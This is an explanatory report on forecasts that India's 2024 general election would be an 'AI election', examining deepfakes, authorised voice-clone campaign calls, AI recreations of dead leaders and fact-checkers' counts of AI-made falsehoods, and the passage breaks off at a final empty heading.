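# Predictions that India's 2024 general election would be the "first AI election", and what happened

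## What was predicted, and by whom

India's 2024 general election filled the 543 elected seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. About 978 million people were registered to vote, making it the largest election in history. Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, and the results came on 4 June. Each constituency elects the candidate with the most votes. The Election Commission, a constitutional body, runs the election and issues conduct rules to the parties. Opinion polls pointed to a decisive win for Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The party instead fell from 303 seats to 240, short of the 272 needed for a majority, and Modi began a third term at the head of a coalition.

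In the months before the vote, journalists, police officers and ministers warned that artificial intelligence would affect the election, mostly for the worse. Some called it India's first "AI election". Their warnings mixed together several expectations and relied heavily on the word "deepfake", which people used for very different things.

### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is speech that software generates from recordings of a person to sound like them. A cheapfake is real footage that someone has cut, relabeled or reused, without AI, so that it misleads.

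*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found journalists and researchers using "deepfake" much more loosely than this, applying it to non-consensual images, any believable AI depiction, any use of AI in representing people, and even everything generative AI produces. A tally of "deepfakes" may therefore include videos that a party commissioned of its own leader. Drawing on interviews in India and Taiwan, the paper sorts AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes or disparages the candidate.

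| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotional | "Soft fake": Modi superimposed on a video of a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a candidate's speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Derogatory | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

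A label or watermark can make the use of AI obvious, but a cartoonish or hyperreal look more often does. Most of the alarm before the vote concerned the bottom right-hand cell.

The grid's two axes leave out consent. A fabricated endorsement by a film star flatters the candidate and hides the use of AI, but the star never agreed to it, and it deceives voters just as an invented gaffe does. Two further terms are therefore useful. A deceptive deepfake is one made without its subject's consent and meant to pass as real, whichever side it helps. An authorised synthetic message is AI-made audio or video of a politician that the politician or party approved, whether or not the voter learns that it is synthetic.

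### The forecasts

The predictions about India were part of a worldwide worry about deepfakes in 2024, when more than half the world's population took part in major elections. Daepp and colleagues describe widespread predictions of a "deepfake deluge". The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told them that in India "basically everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future".

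At the start of 2024 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister of state for information technology, said that India had "woken up earlier" than other countries to the danger because so many of its people are online. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, which the journalist Mitali Mukherjee wrote shortly before the vote, quotes the remark. Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM, was more measured in December 2023, when he told the German broadcaster DW that there were valid concerns, especially in an election season.

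The press went further. In February 2024 an anonymous political consultant told Al Jazeera that manipulating voters with AI was "not being considered a sin by any party". The remark described attitudes in the trade more than it predicted anything, though a prediction was easy to draw from it. In March the South China Morning Post's *India's politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections* cited experts who thought it impossible to stop the spread of AI-generated content. On 1 April a senior Delhi Police officer told the Press Trust of India that deepfake videos and voice cloning "could be massively used during the election campaign", according to Udayavani's *AI-generated deepfake videos, voice cloning emerge as potential threats during election season* (2024).

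The label "first AI election" is harder to attribute to anyone. An opinion article in The Hindu of 2 April 2024 is an early, firmly dated statement of the idea. According to a digest by the exam-coaching site Gokulam Seek IAS, *AI in elections, the good, the bad and the ugly*, the article argued that the election would probably be a milestone for India and that AI would bring a "paradigm shift" in almost every aspect of elections. After the result, the British Asian magazine DESIblitz referred to "what has been called India's first 'artificial intelligence election'" without saying who had called it that.

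Also in April, Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center stressed the increased likelihood of Chinese influence operations aimed at elections, according to Rahul Batra, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the company's concern as China using AI-generated content to influence public opinion and further its geopolitical goals. This warning was about what China might attempt, not whether Indian voters would believe the material.

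Some predictions were published after voting had begun. On 19 April, the first polling day, TRT World's *How disinformation, fake news, and AI threatens India's electoral process* (2024) reported growing concern that AI-generated content might affect the election, "potentially shaping the outcome". Five days later, Asia News Network's *Will AI tip the scales in this year's Lok Sabha election?* (2024), an article from The Statesman, suggested that AI "could potentially replace traditional campaigning". On 27 April, Shankar's *Role of AI in Lok Sabha elections* (2024) called AI "a game-changer" and described candidates' visits to voters' homes as a thing of the past.

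Few of these pieces explained how a fake would influence votes, but Rahul Dogra's *AI threatens to disrupt India's 2024 general elections* did. Dogra argued that deepfakes had been expensive and crude, but now anyone could make a convincing one in seconds for almost nothing. A voter might get a call in the cloned voice of the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar or the actor Amitabh Bachchan recommending a candidate, and many would listen because they idolise these celebrities. Dogra predicted that social media algorithms would carry such material to narrow audiences and that it would sway undecided voters. Dogra expected trolls and third parties to do most of this, since political consultancies would probably advise against official use.

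The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* appeared repeatedly alongside such warnings. It ranked misinformation and disinformation first among risks, and India first among countries for that risk. OTV, an Odisha news channel, cited the report as grounds for alarm about fakes in this campaign. But the ranking comes from a "Global Risks Perception Survey", as Batra's source note shows. Respondents said what worried them. They did not count false posts in India or estimate how many would be AI-made, and the category covers all kinds of false information, most of which needs no AI. The high rank is decent evidence that informed people were anxious about India, but it isn't a forecast of this election, and treating it as one made the other warnings look better supported than they were.

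### What fed the alarm

There were reasons for the anxiety. India had some 400 million WhatsApp users, and outsiders can see little of what circulates in private chats. Gilles Verniers, a political scientist at the Centre for Policy Research, told the Reuters Institute that WhatsApp rumours had led to murders and lynchings. Before Pakistan's election in February 2024, someone had used a fake likeness of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan to urge his followers to boycott the polls.

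Some people also worried that politicians would dismiss real recordings as fakes, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In 2023 K. Annamalai of the BJP released two audio clips in which a Tamil Nadu minister, P. Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan called them AI fabrications. Independent analysts who examined the clips for the news site Rest of World concluded that the first might have been tampered with and that the second was authentic.

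Two videos made the word "deepfake" widely known in November 2023. One was a real deepfake of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna, which drew enormous coverage. The other seemed to show Modi dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance. On 17 November Modi told reporters that the clip looked real but that he had not danced the garba since his schooldays, and that people in villages and small towns had no way to check such things, according to the Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023). The Daily Excelsior's *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis* adds that he warned deepfakes could stoke discontent in a diverse society.

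The dancer was a lookalike named Vikas Mahante. On 9 November, eight days before Modi spoke, Hazel Gandhi (2023) reported for BOOM in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba* that Mahante had confirmed the footage showed him at a Diwali event in Britain. Modi nevertheless told journalists that he had been "a victim of a deep fake video". On 21 November, Naik (2023), in *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip*, reported Modi's words alongside Mahante's account. The correction spread less widely than the warning, and during the 2024 campaign the Millennium Post's *AI in elections* still brought up the clip in a discussion of AI's dangers.

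Modi's warning about deepfakes, the most prominent in India, relied on a video that involved no AI. People had shared real footage of one man as footage of another, which makes it a cheapfake. His point about villagers who cannot verify what they see still holds, but the example shows that a misleading video needs little technology.

### Was it the first?

If "first AI election" means the first Indian campaign to use AI-made video, it was the Delhi state assembly election of 2020, four years before the general election. On 7 February, the day before the vote, two videos of Manoj Tiwari, the BJP's Delhi president, circulated on WhatsApp. In one he appeared to speak English and in the other Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect common among the migrant workers the party wanted to reach. VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) reported that the communications firm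 The Ideaz Factory had made them. The firm trained a lip-sync algorithm on Tiwari's speeches to turn sounds into mouth shapes, hired a dubbing artist to imitate him reading a script, and fitted the lips in an existing video to the new audio. The party had vetted and approved the script, and the use of AI was hidden, which makes the videos authorised synthetic messages with hidden AI in the terms above.

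Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the Delhi BJP's social media, told VICE that the videos went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. The second figure is doubtful because WhatsApp then capped groups at 256 members, so 5,800 full groups would have held under 1.5 million people. The rest would have to come from forwarding that nobody documented. Bakshi's account also changed. The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* quotes him elsewhere denying that the party had initiated the videos and calling the BJP "the victim of this technology". Sagar Vishnoi of The Ideaz Factory rejected the word "deepfake", saying the intent was harmless, but conceded that the video should have carried a disclaimer.

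The forecasts of 2024 partly repeated what people had said in 2020. Archis Chowdhury (2020), in *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*, asked whether to expect more deepfakes. Pratik Sinha, founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, told VICE that deepfakes would be "a supercharger" for Indian misinformation. His team had been unable to tell that the Tiwari videos were fake. Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle, a civic technology project, thought that even approved uses let "the genie out of the bottle", because other firms would find worse uses.

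State elections in late 2023 set further precedents. Local Samosa, an online magazine, mentions a cloned voice of Ashok Gehlot, then chief minister of Rajasthan, and a deepfake clip of the quiz show Kaun Banega Crorepati. New Lines Magazine reported that voice clones were used in Madhya Pradesh to doctor politicians' remarks. In December 2023, after software translated his Hindi speech for a Tamil-speaking audience, Modi said "I am using AI technology for the first time", Business Standard reported. That may have been true of him, but his party had used AI before.

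The label is accurate in a narrower sense, because 2024 was India's first national election in which any party or individual could afford convincing fakes. The previous Lok Sabha election, in 2019, took place before cheap generative tools existed, and even in 2020 Vishnoi admitted that his firm's technology could not yet synthesise Tiwari's voice. By 2024 campaigns could clone voices and no longer needed a dubbing artist.

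### Doubts before the vote

Some people doubted the predictions at the time, and their reasons were more substantial than most of the warnings. Verniers told the Reuters Institute that social scientists were not yet measuring how deepfakes affected the campaign. The evidence so far was anecdotal, and most examples were innocuous, such as deepfakes of dead politicians giving speeches. He also doubted that technology could replace door-to-door campaigners. The BJP had nearly 900,000 volunteers on the ground in 2019, and he thought they gave the party its advantage. He saw social media as one of several ways to establish Modi's image in the public mind.

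Prateek Waghre, who headed the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, thought it was secondary whether deepfakes deserved their own category. Hardly anyone had studied what news Indians consume, or whether and how regular exposure to partisan and false material affects them. Without that research, it is hard to see how anyone could have known what AI would add.

The computer scientist Deepak P told the Deccan Herald on 8 March 2024 that disinformation is a socio-political problem rather than a technological one, and that independent media and political literacy are the best protection (Bhaumik 2024, *Battle of ballots in the age of AI*). Much election-time disinformation in India targets minorities, he said, and detection tools do nothing about that. He also expected deepfakes to keep outpacing detection, and thought traditional fact-checking could not debunk AI-generated images.

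### Three claims to test

The forecasts are hard to score because they are hedged with "could", "may" and "potentially", and a prediction that deepfakes could change an election is consistent with any result. None of the warnings quoted here included a probability or specified how many fakes would count as a deluge. The available figures were about money. The Statesman's article put the market opportunity at 500 crore rupees, roughly $60 million, and Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, later cited a reported projection that parties would spend $50 million on AI-generated content.

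The hedged predictions involve three claims: that campaigns would use AI widely, that people would use it to deceive, and that the deception would change votes. The Delhi police officer's warning is about the scale of use, particularly misuse. TRT World's phrase "shaping the outcome" is accurate only if all three claims are true. *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay's review of the evidence after the 2024 elections, breaks the fear into similar steps, all of them necessary: someone has to make the false content, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them.

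The claim of wide use is the easiest to establish. It would be true if several large parties, in many states, routinely sent voters AI-made material rather than only in pilots. Contracts, call records and posts on official accounts would show this, but a party's own estimate of its reach would not, judging by the Tiwari figure.

A single confirmed case of deception shows only that deception happened. Testing the prediction of a deluge requires measuring prevalence, the share of all content in a defined sample that is AI-made. The sample could be all the items that fact-checkers examined over some period, or a selection of the messages that WhatsApp users received. A list of notorious fakes cannot show prevalence because it leaves out the rest of the content, and it grows with the effort people put into looking. The AI-made share also has to be broken down to separate deceptive deepfakes from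 jokes and authorised messages.

Showing that the fakes affected voters requires the most evidence. Researchers would have to compare how views or votes changed among people who saw the fakes and similar people who did not. Asking people whether a message is persuasive is not enough because, as Simon and Altay note, such ratings produce much larger effects than studies that track actual changes in attitude. To have changed the outcome, the fakes would also have had to shift enough votes in enough close constituencies. This is conceivable, since the BJP lost 63 seats between 2019 and 2024 although its national vote share fell by only 0.8 of a percentage point. But any cause of a small shift in votes could have led to such losses, so the seat count cannot show that AI was among the causes.

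## How parties used AI with their candidates' approval

The prediction that campaigns would use AI widely came true. The BJP, its main rival Congress and the two largest regional parties of Tamil Nadu all put out AI-made speech or video, some of it on their official accounts. Small AI firms worked for politicians from Sikkim to Andhra Pradesh. But shortly before voting began, The Secretariat's *In Elections 2024, Don't Believe Everything You See ... It's AI, Stupid!* reported that most of the BJP's and Congress's social media staff still relied on traditional graphics. Nilesh Christopher, who led much of the reporting on the subject, thought the label "AI election" premature and called 2024 "the year of AI experiments" in New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*.

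It is harder to say how much of this material voters received or what it cost, because almost every figure comes from people who sell it.

### A call in a cloned voice

A cloned-voice call begins with recordings of the politician. In April 2024 reporters for the technology magazine Wired watched Divyendra Singh Jadoun film Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP worker in Ajmer, Rajasthan, talking in front of a green screen for about 15 minutes. Jadoun, a former student politician, runs the firm Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions and calls himself The Indian Deepfaker. It hardly mattered what Rathore said, because Jadoun needed only the sound of his voice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 668* reproduces most of the Wired article. Another firm, Muonium AI, worked from 20 minutes of speech and a few photographs, according to Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape*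 (2025). For calls in Modi's voice, somebody used speeches already online.

Software uses recordings of a politician's voice to build a clone that can read out any text. The campaign writes a script with a gap for the voter's name and fills in the names from a contact list. An automated system then dials the numbers. During the 2023 state elections, a company called iToConnect made 20 million of these calls, each 30 seconds long, in Telugu for 15 politicians. Some were requests for votes, and others were birthday or religious holiday greetings.

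Most of the calls in 2024 were one-way, but Jadoun's firm sold a two-way version, in which AI composes a reply to whatever the voter says and speaks it in the politician's voice. The system records and transcribes each conversation so that the campaign can search it for the concerns of particular groups. Sagar Vishnoi, the consultant behind the Manoj Tiwari videos of 2020, said such calls could survey a million people in a day.

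Abhishek Pasupulety of iToConnect told Wired that a call from a human in a call centre costs about 4 rupees (5 US cents), eight times as much as an AI call, which therefore costs about half a rupee. Jadoun's two-way calls cost more, at 2 rupees a minute. A traditional recorded call that doesn't include the recipient's name is cheaper than either kind of AI call, so campaigns were paying extra for personalisation.

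The best-known national figure is more than 50 million voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began. Wired got it from "one of the country's largest business messaging operators", which it did not name. Nieman Lab, a journalism site, quoted the sentence without the attribution, which made one anonymous company's statement look like an established count. DiResta (2026), in *Democracy vs Deepfakes*, wrote more cautiously that the calls "reportedly" went out.

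The figure of 50 million calls is plausible, because a messaging operator can count the calls on its own network. iToConnect reported 25 million over two weeks in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, though it is unclear whether the 50 million includes these. But both companies profit from the impression that everyone is buying these calls, and neither said how many people picked up or listened past the greeting. If every call had reached a different person, 50 million calls would have reached about one in twenty registered voters.

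### The $50 million

At half a rupee each, 50 million calls would cost about $300,000, less than 1% of the $50 million that Indian parties are said to have spent on AI content.

The $50 million figure seems to originate with the technology news site Rest of World in May 2024. Best of AI's *AI companies are making millions producing election content in India* (2024), a summary of the Rest of World article, says parties were "projected to spend over $50 million" but not who made the projection. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections*, written during the voting, attributes the figure to Rest of World but gives it as "up to $50 million", which changes a minimum to a maximum. On 24 May, Shukla (2024) wrote in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* that parties "are estimated to spend" over $50 million, also without citing a source.

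After the results, publications began to describe the projected spending as money already spent, though nobody appears to have counted it in the meantime. Vandinika Shukla and the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in June that parties had "spent an estimated US$50 million" on authorised content, in Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*. A policy paper from DGAP, a German think tank, then cited them for the figure. *Generative AI's Growing Impact On Democracy*, from IRI, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, put it at "upwards of $50 million".

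People in the trade gave much lower estimates. Vishnoi told The Secretariat that all parties together would spend 400 to 500 million rupees ($5 to $6 million) on AI. Laha Roy (2024), in *LS Elections 2024*, quotes the head of a digital agency who estimated 800 million to 1 billion rupees ($10 to $12 million), but he included voter research and media planning. These figures are also guesses, but they come from named sources.

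The individual prices don't obviously add up to $50 million either. Senthil Nayagam, who founded Muonium AI, told Rest of World that each candidate was willing to spend over a million rupees ($12,000) on AI. *How AI Synthesised Media Shapes Voter Perception*, in Al Jazeera Journalism Review, repeats his remark. At that price, it would take about 4,000 paying candidates to reach $50 million, or more than seven for every seat. Jadoun, perhaps India's most famous maker of AI campaign material, had earned $55,000 from five campaigns when Wired interviewed him. The $50 million figure is best treated as a guess of unknown origin that may be ten times too high. Even if it is right, it is about 0.3% of the $16 billion that the Centre for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost.

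### Messages from the living and the dead

Rathore was one of more than 18 million BJP volunteers, not a candidate. His job was to remind people what they had received from the government's welfare programmes, such as pensions, cooking gas cylinders and cash payments for pregnant women. Doing this in person would have meant months of travelling around Rajasthan. With Jadoun's help, he could send voters a WhatsApp video that greeted them by name, mentioned the benefits they had received and asked for their vote. The plan was to reach 300,000 people around Ajmer. This depended on the party knowing which benefits each voter had received, which is a privacy problem whether or not AI makes the video.

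Agencies told Laha Roy that a package covering video production and delivery to about 400,000 people cost 3.2 to 4.7 million rupees. That is 8 to 12 rupees per person, at least twice the price of a call from a human. Campaigns were presumably comparing the price with something other than calls. Marketplace's *The dark side of AI in India's election*, a BBC report, says parties could reach voters for a tenth of the cost of big rallies. Parties also used the technology to contact their own workers. Jadoun told FairPlanet's *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election* that his firm had once sent personalised messages from a leader to a million party workers within hours.

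In Tamil Nadu, parties used AI to recreate their dead leaders. In January 2024, an AI-generated video shown at a party's youth conference, with the party's authorisation, featured its late leader M. Karunanidhi in his usual yellow scarf and dark glasses. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister, had died in 2018. His likeness also appeared at the launch of a friend's memoir. Nayagam, who made the Karunanidhi video, told Shukla that people in the film industry had approached him about the launch, which was supposed to be private, and that it "quickly became viral and political".

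The following month, the official account of the rival party, the AIADMK, posted a clip in the voice of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. In the clip, quoted in Dawn's *Ghost in the machine*, the voice says, "We have a corrupt and useless state government." The company IndiaSpeaks Research Lab also phoned voters with a synthetic version of her voice endorsing a candidate. It had her party's permission but not her family's.

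Some politicians received AI-generated endorsements from their dead fathers. Jadoun made a video of Y.S. Rajasekhara Reddy, who died in a helicopter crash in 2009, supporting his son Jagan Mohan Reddy, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. According to Outlook India, nobody posted the video officially, but it spread widely on WhatsApp. The Congress politician Vijay Vasanth's team used AI to make his late father appear to tell voters in Kanyakumari that Vasanth was the "rightful heir" to their affection.

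Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, counted AI clips of dead politicians among "the most disturbing content" of the campaign. The clips probably fooled few people into thinking the politicians were alive, since voters in Tamil Nadu know that Jayalalithaa is dead. But a dead politician cannot consent to the script, and whoever gives permission instead, whether a party or a son, usually stands to gain from the endorsement. Voters may also assume that the words reflect something the leader really said or wanted, when a campaign wrote them years after the leader died.

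### Translation and dubbing

India has 22 official languages, and Modi campaigns mainly in Hindi, which is of little use in much of the south. At an event in December 2023, he announced that he was using AI for the first time and asked the audience to put on earphones. They heard his Hindi speech in Tamil a couple of seconds later, translated by Bhashini, a system developed by the Indian government. Shukla and Schneier report that Modi's own app also carried his speeches with AI voiceovers in eight languages, including Punjabi and Malayalam.

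Translation was the least troubling use of AI in the campaign, because the words are the politician's own and a listener wearing earphones knows they are being translated. But a dubbed clip forwarded on WhatsApp can give the impression that the politician speaks the voter's language, as the Tiwari videos did in 2020. It was also not always clear whether the politician had approved the translation. Schneier on Security mentions AI firms that advertised themselves by circulating their own regional-language versions of Modi's monthly radio programme in a clone of his voice.

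### The dancing politicians

Parties also made fakes that they expected everyone to recognise. Early in the campaign, Congress posted a video on Instagram, where it had 6 million followers. The video put Modi's face on the singer of a song called "Chor" ("thief"), and a clone of Modi's voice sang new lyrics about his ties to business tycoons. The BJP replied with footage of Modi among crowds, set to a patriotic song in the cloned voice of Mahendra Kapoor, a singer who died in 2008. Modi had obviously not approved the Congress video, so it was not an authorised message in the sense used here, but Congress was not trying to pass it off as real.

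In May, social media users shared two very similar videos made with Viggle, a free online tool. One showed Modi dancing on a stage in place of the rapper Lil Yachty. Modi shared it himself and wrote that "such creativity in peak poll season is truly a delight". The other showed Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and an opponent of Modi. Police in Kolkata, the state capital, warned the person who posted it of "strict penal action", according to GZERO Media's *Dreams of a dancing Modi*. The anonymous user told Reuters that the video would stay up.

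Dawn's *Dance videos of Modi, rival turn up AI heat in Indian election* notes that such videos have near-perfect shadows and hand movements and can sometimes mislead even experienced internet users. But probably few people believed that either leader had performed a rapper's stage entrance. The two videos used the same technology and made the same joke, but the authorities reacted to them differently. Prateek Waghre, who had doubted before the vote that deepfakes needed their own category, draws the same contrast in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026). The legal risk of posting a parody depended on whom it mocked and who controlled the local police.

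### When the voter thinks the call is live

After iToConnect's calls in 2023, voters came to party offices to say how pleased they were that the candidate had phoned and known their names. Neither they nor the party workers knew that the voice was a machine's, and the workers rang the company to find out what was going on.

The candidate had approved these calls and stood by the script, so they don't count as deceptive deepfakes. But voters still wrongly believed that the candidate had taken the time to call them, and this mattered to them. Consultants told Wired that rural voters often feel important when someone in a high position phones them, and the campaigns were paying in large part for that feeling.

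Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organisation Witness, rejected the defence that people enjoyed the calls: "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception." But people are used to personalised letters and emails, as Wired notes, and hardly anyone thinks a minister typed the name at the top of a mass mailing. People could come to see phone calls the same way, and unlabelled calls would then mislead far fewer of them. In 2024, however, many voters had never heard of voice cloning, so an unlabelled call was deceptive, though less so than a fabricated speech.

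Two-way calls raise another problem because the politician approves the system without seeing each answer. If the software generates a promise of a new road, it is unclear whether the candidate has promised anything. Voters may also think they are complaining to their representative when they are in effect answering a survey. Jadoun himself told Shukla that the agents used for these calls were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes".

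Disclosure would deal with much of this. Jadoun said that his calls included two notices that they were AI-powered, though he accepted that this might not be enough, since "not everyone knows what to make of" an AI label. Shukla also doubted that labels on videos would work, because people pass on entertaining or emotional clips from friends regardless of any watermark. Disclosure also has a commercial drawback, because a call is less appealing if it opens with a notice that the candidate isn't on the line.

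### A net positive?

Shukla and Schneier concluded in June 2024 that AI had been "a net positive for democracy". They argued that campaigns had used it mainly to reach voters, including poor and rural ones, in their own languages, and that consensual uses like these make politics more accessible. They hoped that voters would eventually be able to reply to such messages and tell representatives what they needed. IRI adds that, with safeguards, cheap outreach could help campaigns with few resources compete with richer ones.

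The case is strongest for translation and weaker for the calls. Schneier on Security describes the calls under the heading "Deepfakes without the deception", but many of the people who answered didn't know they were hearing a cloned voice. The essay presents the dead leaders' appearances as authorised but doesn't address who was entitled to authorise them. It calls the parties' spending "largely successful" but gives no measure of success. It also suggests that the BJP's unexpected losses highlight AI's democratic potential. This doesn't follow, because the BJP was a keen user of AI too and nothing connects the losses to anyone's use of it.

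No published study seems to have measured how Indian voters responded to authorised synthetic messages in this election. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, measured how common AI-made images were on WhatsApp, not how voters responded to them. The evidence for persuasion consists of the delighted visitors to party offices, one provider's statement that people stay on the line longer for AI calls, and Rathore's belief that "such calls can help with swing voters". A campaign could have tested this fairly easily by randomly assigning people on its contact list to get a cloned call, an ordinary recording or nothing, and then asking all three groups how they voted. The firms had the lists and the dialling systems, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

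## Deceptive fakes: the main cases and the counts

People used AI to deceive voters in 2024, and officials of a major party helped spread some of the fakes. But deceptive deepfakes made up only a few per cent of the false claims that fact-checkers examined. The fakes that caused the most controversy were also cruder than the forecasts had suggested. None of the three cases below relied on AI-made pictures, and one involved no AI at all.

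### Two film stars

In mid-April, just before voting began, deepfake videos showed two Bollywood stars criticising Modi and asking people to vote for Congress. The video of Aamir Khan ran for 30 seconds and the one of Ranveer Singh for 41, according to The Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024).

The footage of Khan came from a ten-year-old promotional clip for an episode about voting rights in his television series Satyamev Jayate. The Indian broadcaster NDTV found that the new soundtrack replaced "1 crore" (10 million) with "15 lakh" (1.5 million), and the time of the broadcast with a warning about "jumla promises". Jumla means empty rhetoric, and 15 lakh rupees is the sum that Modi's opponents accuse him of promising every Indian in 2014. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his team separated the voice from the music and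 concluded that the voice was fake. Newschecker (2024) reported that they thought the maker had swapped the audio without trying to match Khan's lips.

Singh's clip was similar. The detection company Contrails AI found that its frames were real but the voice was cloned throughout, according to a fact-check on NDTV. In the real version, which the news agency ANI posted on 14 April, Singh praised Modi, as Index on Censorship notes. Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson, posted the fake on her verified account. Congress functionaries also shared the Khan video, Hazel Gandhi reported for BOOM in *Congress Functionaries Share AI Voice Clone Of Aamir Khan Targeting PM Modi* (2024). It isn't clear who made either video.

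The videos were exposed quickly. Gandhi's article came out on 16 April, the day Khan's spokesperson called the video "fake and completely untrue", and Khan went to the police a day later. Singh warned followers about deepfakes on 19 April, the first day of voting. Facebook, X and at least eight fact-checking sites described the videos as altered. By then people had viewed them more than half a million times in about a week, according to a Reuters review in Eastern Eye (2024). Gupta and Mathews found no official update on the police complaints by late September.

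### A phone call that never happened

In May, Swati Maliwal, an upper-house MP for the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), accused an aide to Arvind Kejriwal, the party's leader and Delhi's chief minister, of assaulting her at Kejriwal's residence. AAP rejected the allegation. Shortly before Delhi voted on 25 May, a "leaked" phone call spread online. In it, Maliwal seemed to tell Dhruv Rathee, a popular YouTuber, that the assault had happened in front of Kejriwal and his wife, and to ask Rathee not to make a video about it.

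Both voices were synthetic. One X post with the audio had over 91,600 views when Rebelo (2024) wrote about it for Decode, BOOM's investigations section. Rebelo saw no user-written corrections on such posts.

This fake was harder to expose than the actors' videos. Anyone who found Khan's 2014 promo could hear what the forger had changed, but the phone call had no original. BOOM relied on two detection tools, one from Contrails AI and the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur's Itisaar, which both classed the audio as AI-generated. Such tools are less reliable on speech mixed with noise or music. The story was also plausible because the forger had added to an allegation Maliwal had made.

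Two other fakes that circulated in Delhi that week used cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to announce that AAP's candidate in West Delhi was ahead in the polls. A Facebook page called West Delhi Welfare Society spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees (up to $60) promoting each one.

### The "deepfake" of Amit Shah

While voting was under way, hundreds of social media users shared a video in which the home minister, Amit Shah, appeared to promise that a re-elected BJP would abolish reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. In the original video, from the 2023 state election campaign in Telangana, Shah had promised to end reservation for Muslims in that state. The edit required only basic software, which makes the video a cheapfake, and Thomson Reuters Foundation's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in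 India* used it as the leading example.

The BJP and several mainstream news organisations nonetheless called it a deepfake, according to the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts (2024). A count of deepfakes based on headlines would therefore have included the Shah video. The mislabelling also made AI look like a bigger part of the campaign's disinformation than it was.

Politicians could also use the word "deepfake" to dismiss real footage. When a video spread of the BJP's Dinesh Yadav blaming unemployment on population growth, Yadav and party leaders called it a deepfake, but Logically Facts examined the original footage and found no sign of manipulation. This tactic's benefit to politicians, known as the liar's dividend, does not depend on anyone making a deepfake.

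### What the fact-checkers counted

Three organisations published figures for the campaign. BOOM's *2024 Elections Report* (Nidhi Jacob, 2024) was the most detailed, covering 258 election fact-checks that the site had published in English, Hindi and Bangla. Twelve involved AI: nine voice clones and three "deepfakes", a word BOOM uses here for manipulated video. Logically Facts found eight AI cases among 224 fact-checks. Shakti was a Google-funded project in which more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms shared and translated fact-checks. Its coordinator, Syed Nazakat, told Nyariki in an interview for the journalism institute Poynter that 2% of the fact-checked content was AI-generated, "far less than we expected". BOOM later published a count covering all subjects for the whole year.

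| Count | Period in 2024 | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOOM, election only (Jacob) | 1 March to 31 May | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Logically Facts, election only | 1 February to 4 June | 224 | 8 | 3.6% |
| Shakti (Nyariki) | Three months | Over 6,600 | Not given | 2% |
| BOOM, all subjects | Whole year | 1,291 | 108 | 8.4% |

These counts aren't independent. The Khan and Singh videos appear in both BOOM's and Logically Facts' election counts, and BOOM was a partner in Shakti, as GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India’s National Elections* (2024) explains. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) repeats the 2% figure, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Nazakat's company, DataLEADS, cooperated on that analysis.

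The Shakti figure is the least reliable of the three. It is unclear whether the 6,600 fact-checks include translations of the same article, which could raise or lower the percentage depending on which articles newsrooms translated. Nazakat's examples of AI content also include videos of dead politicians endorsing candidates, some of which parties had authorised. If the figure counts those authorised videos, the deceptive share would be below 2%.

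In BOOM's election count, 111 fact-checks, or 43%, dealt with old or unrelated footage passed off as new, about nine times as many as dealt with AI. Another 53 dealt with cropped, morphed or otherwise doctored media. Logically Facts also put old and unrelated footage at about 43%. Deepfakes draw readers, so BOOM's managers had little reason to play AI down, and the low AI count is fairly credible as a description of what the site debunked.

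In BOOM's annual count, AI was rarer in election falsehoods than in other kinds. By the end of the year the site had published 307 fact-checks about the election, and still only 12 of them (3.9%) involved AI. Among the other 984 fact-checks, the share was 9.8%. Fake investment schemes and health products accounted for 26 AI cases, more than twice as many as the election. AI fakes targeted the cricketer Virat Kohli more than any other public figure.

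### Voices more than faces

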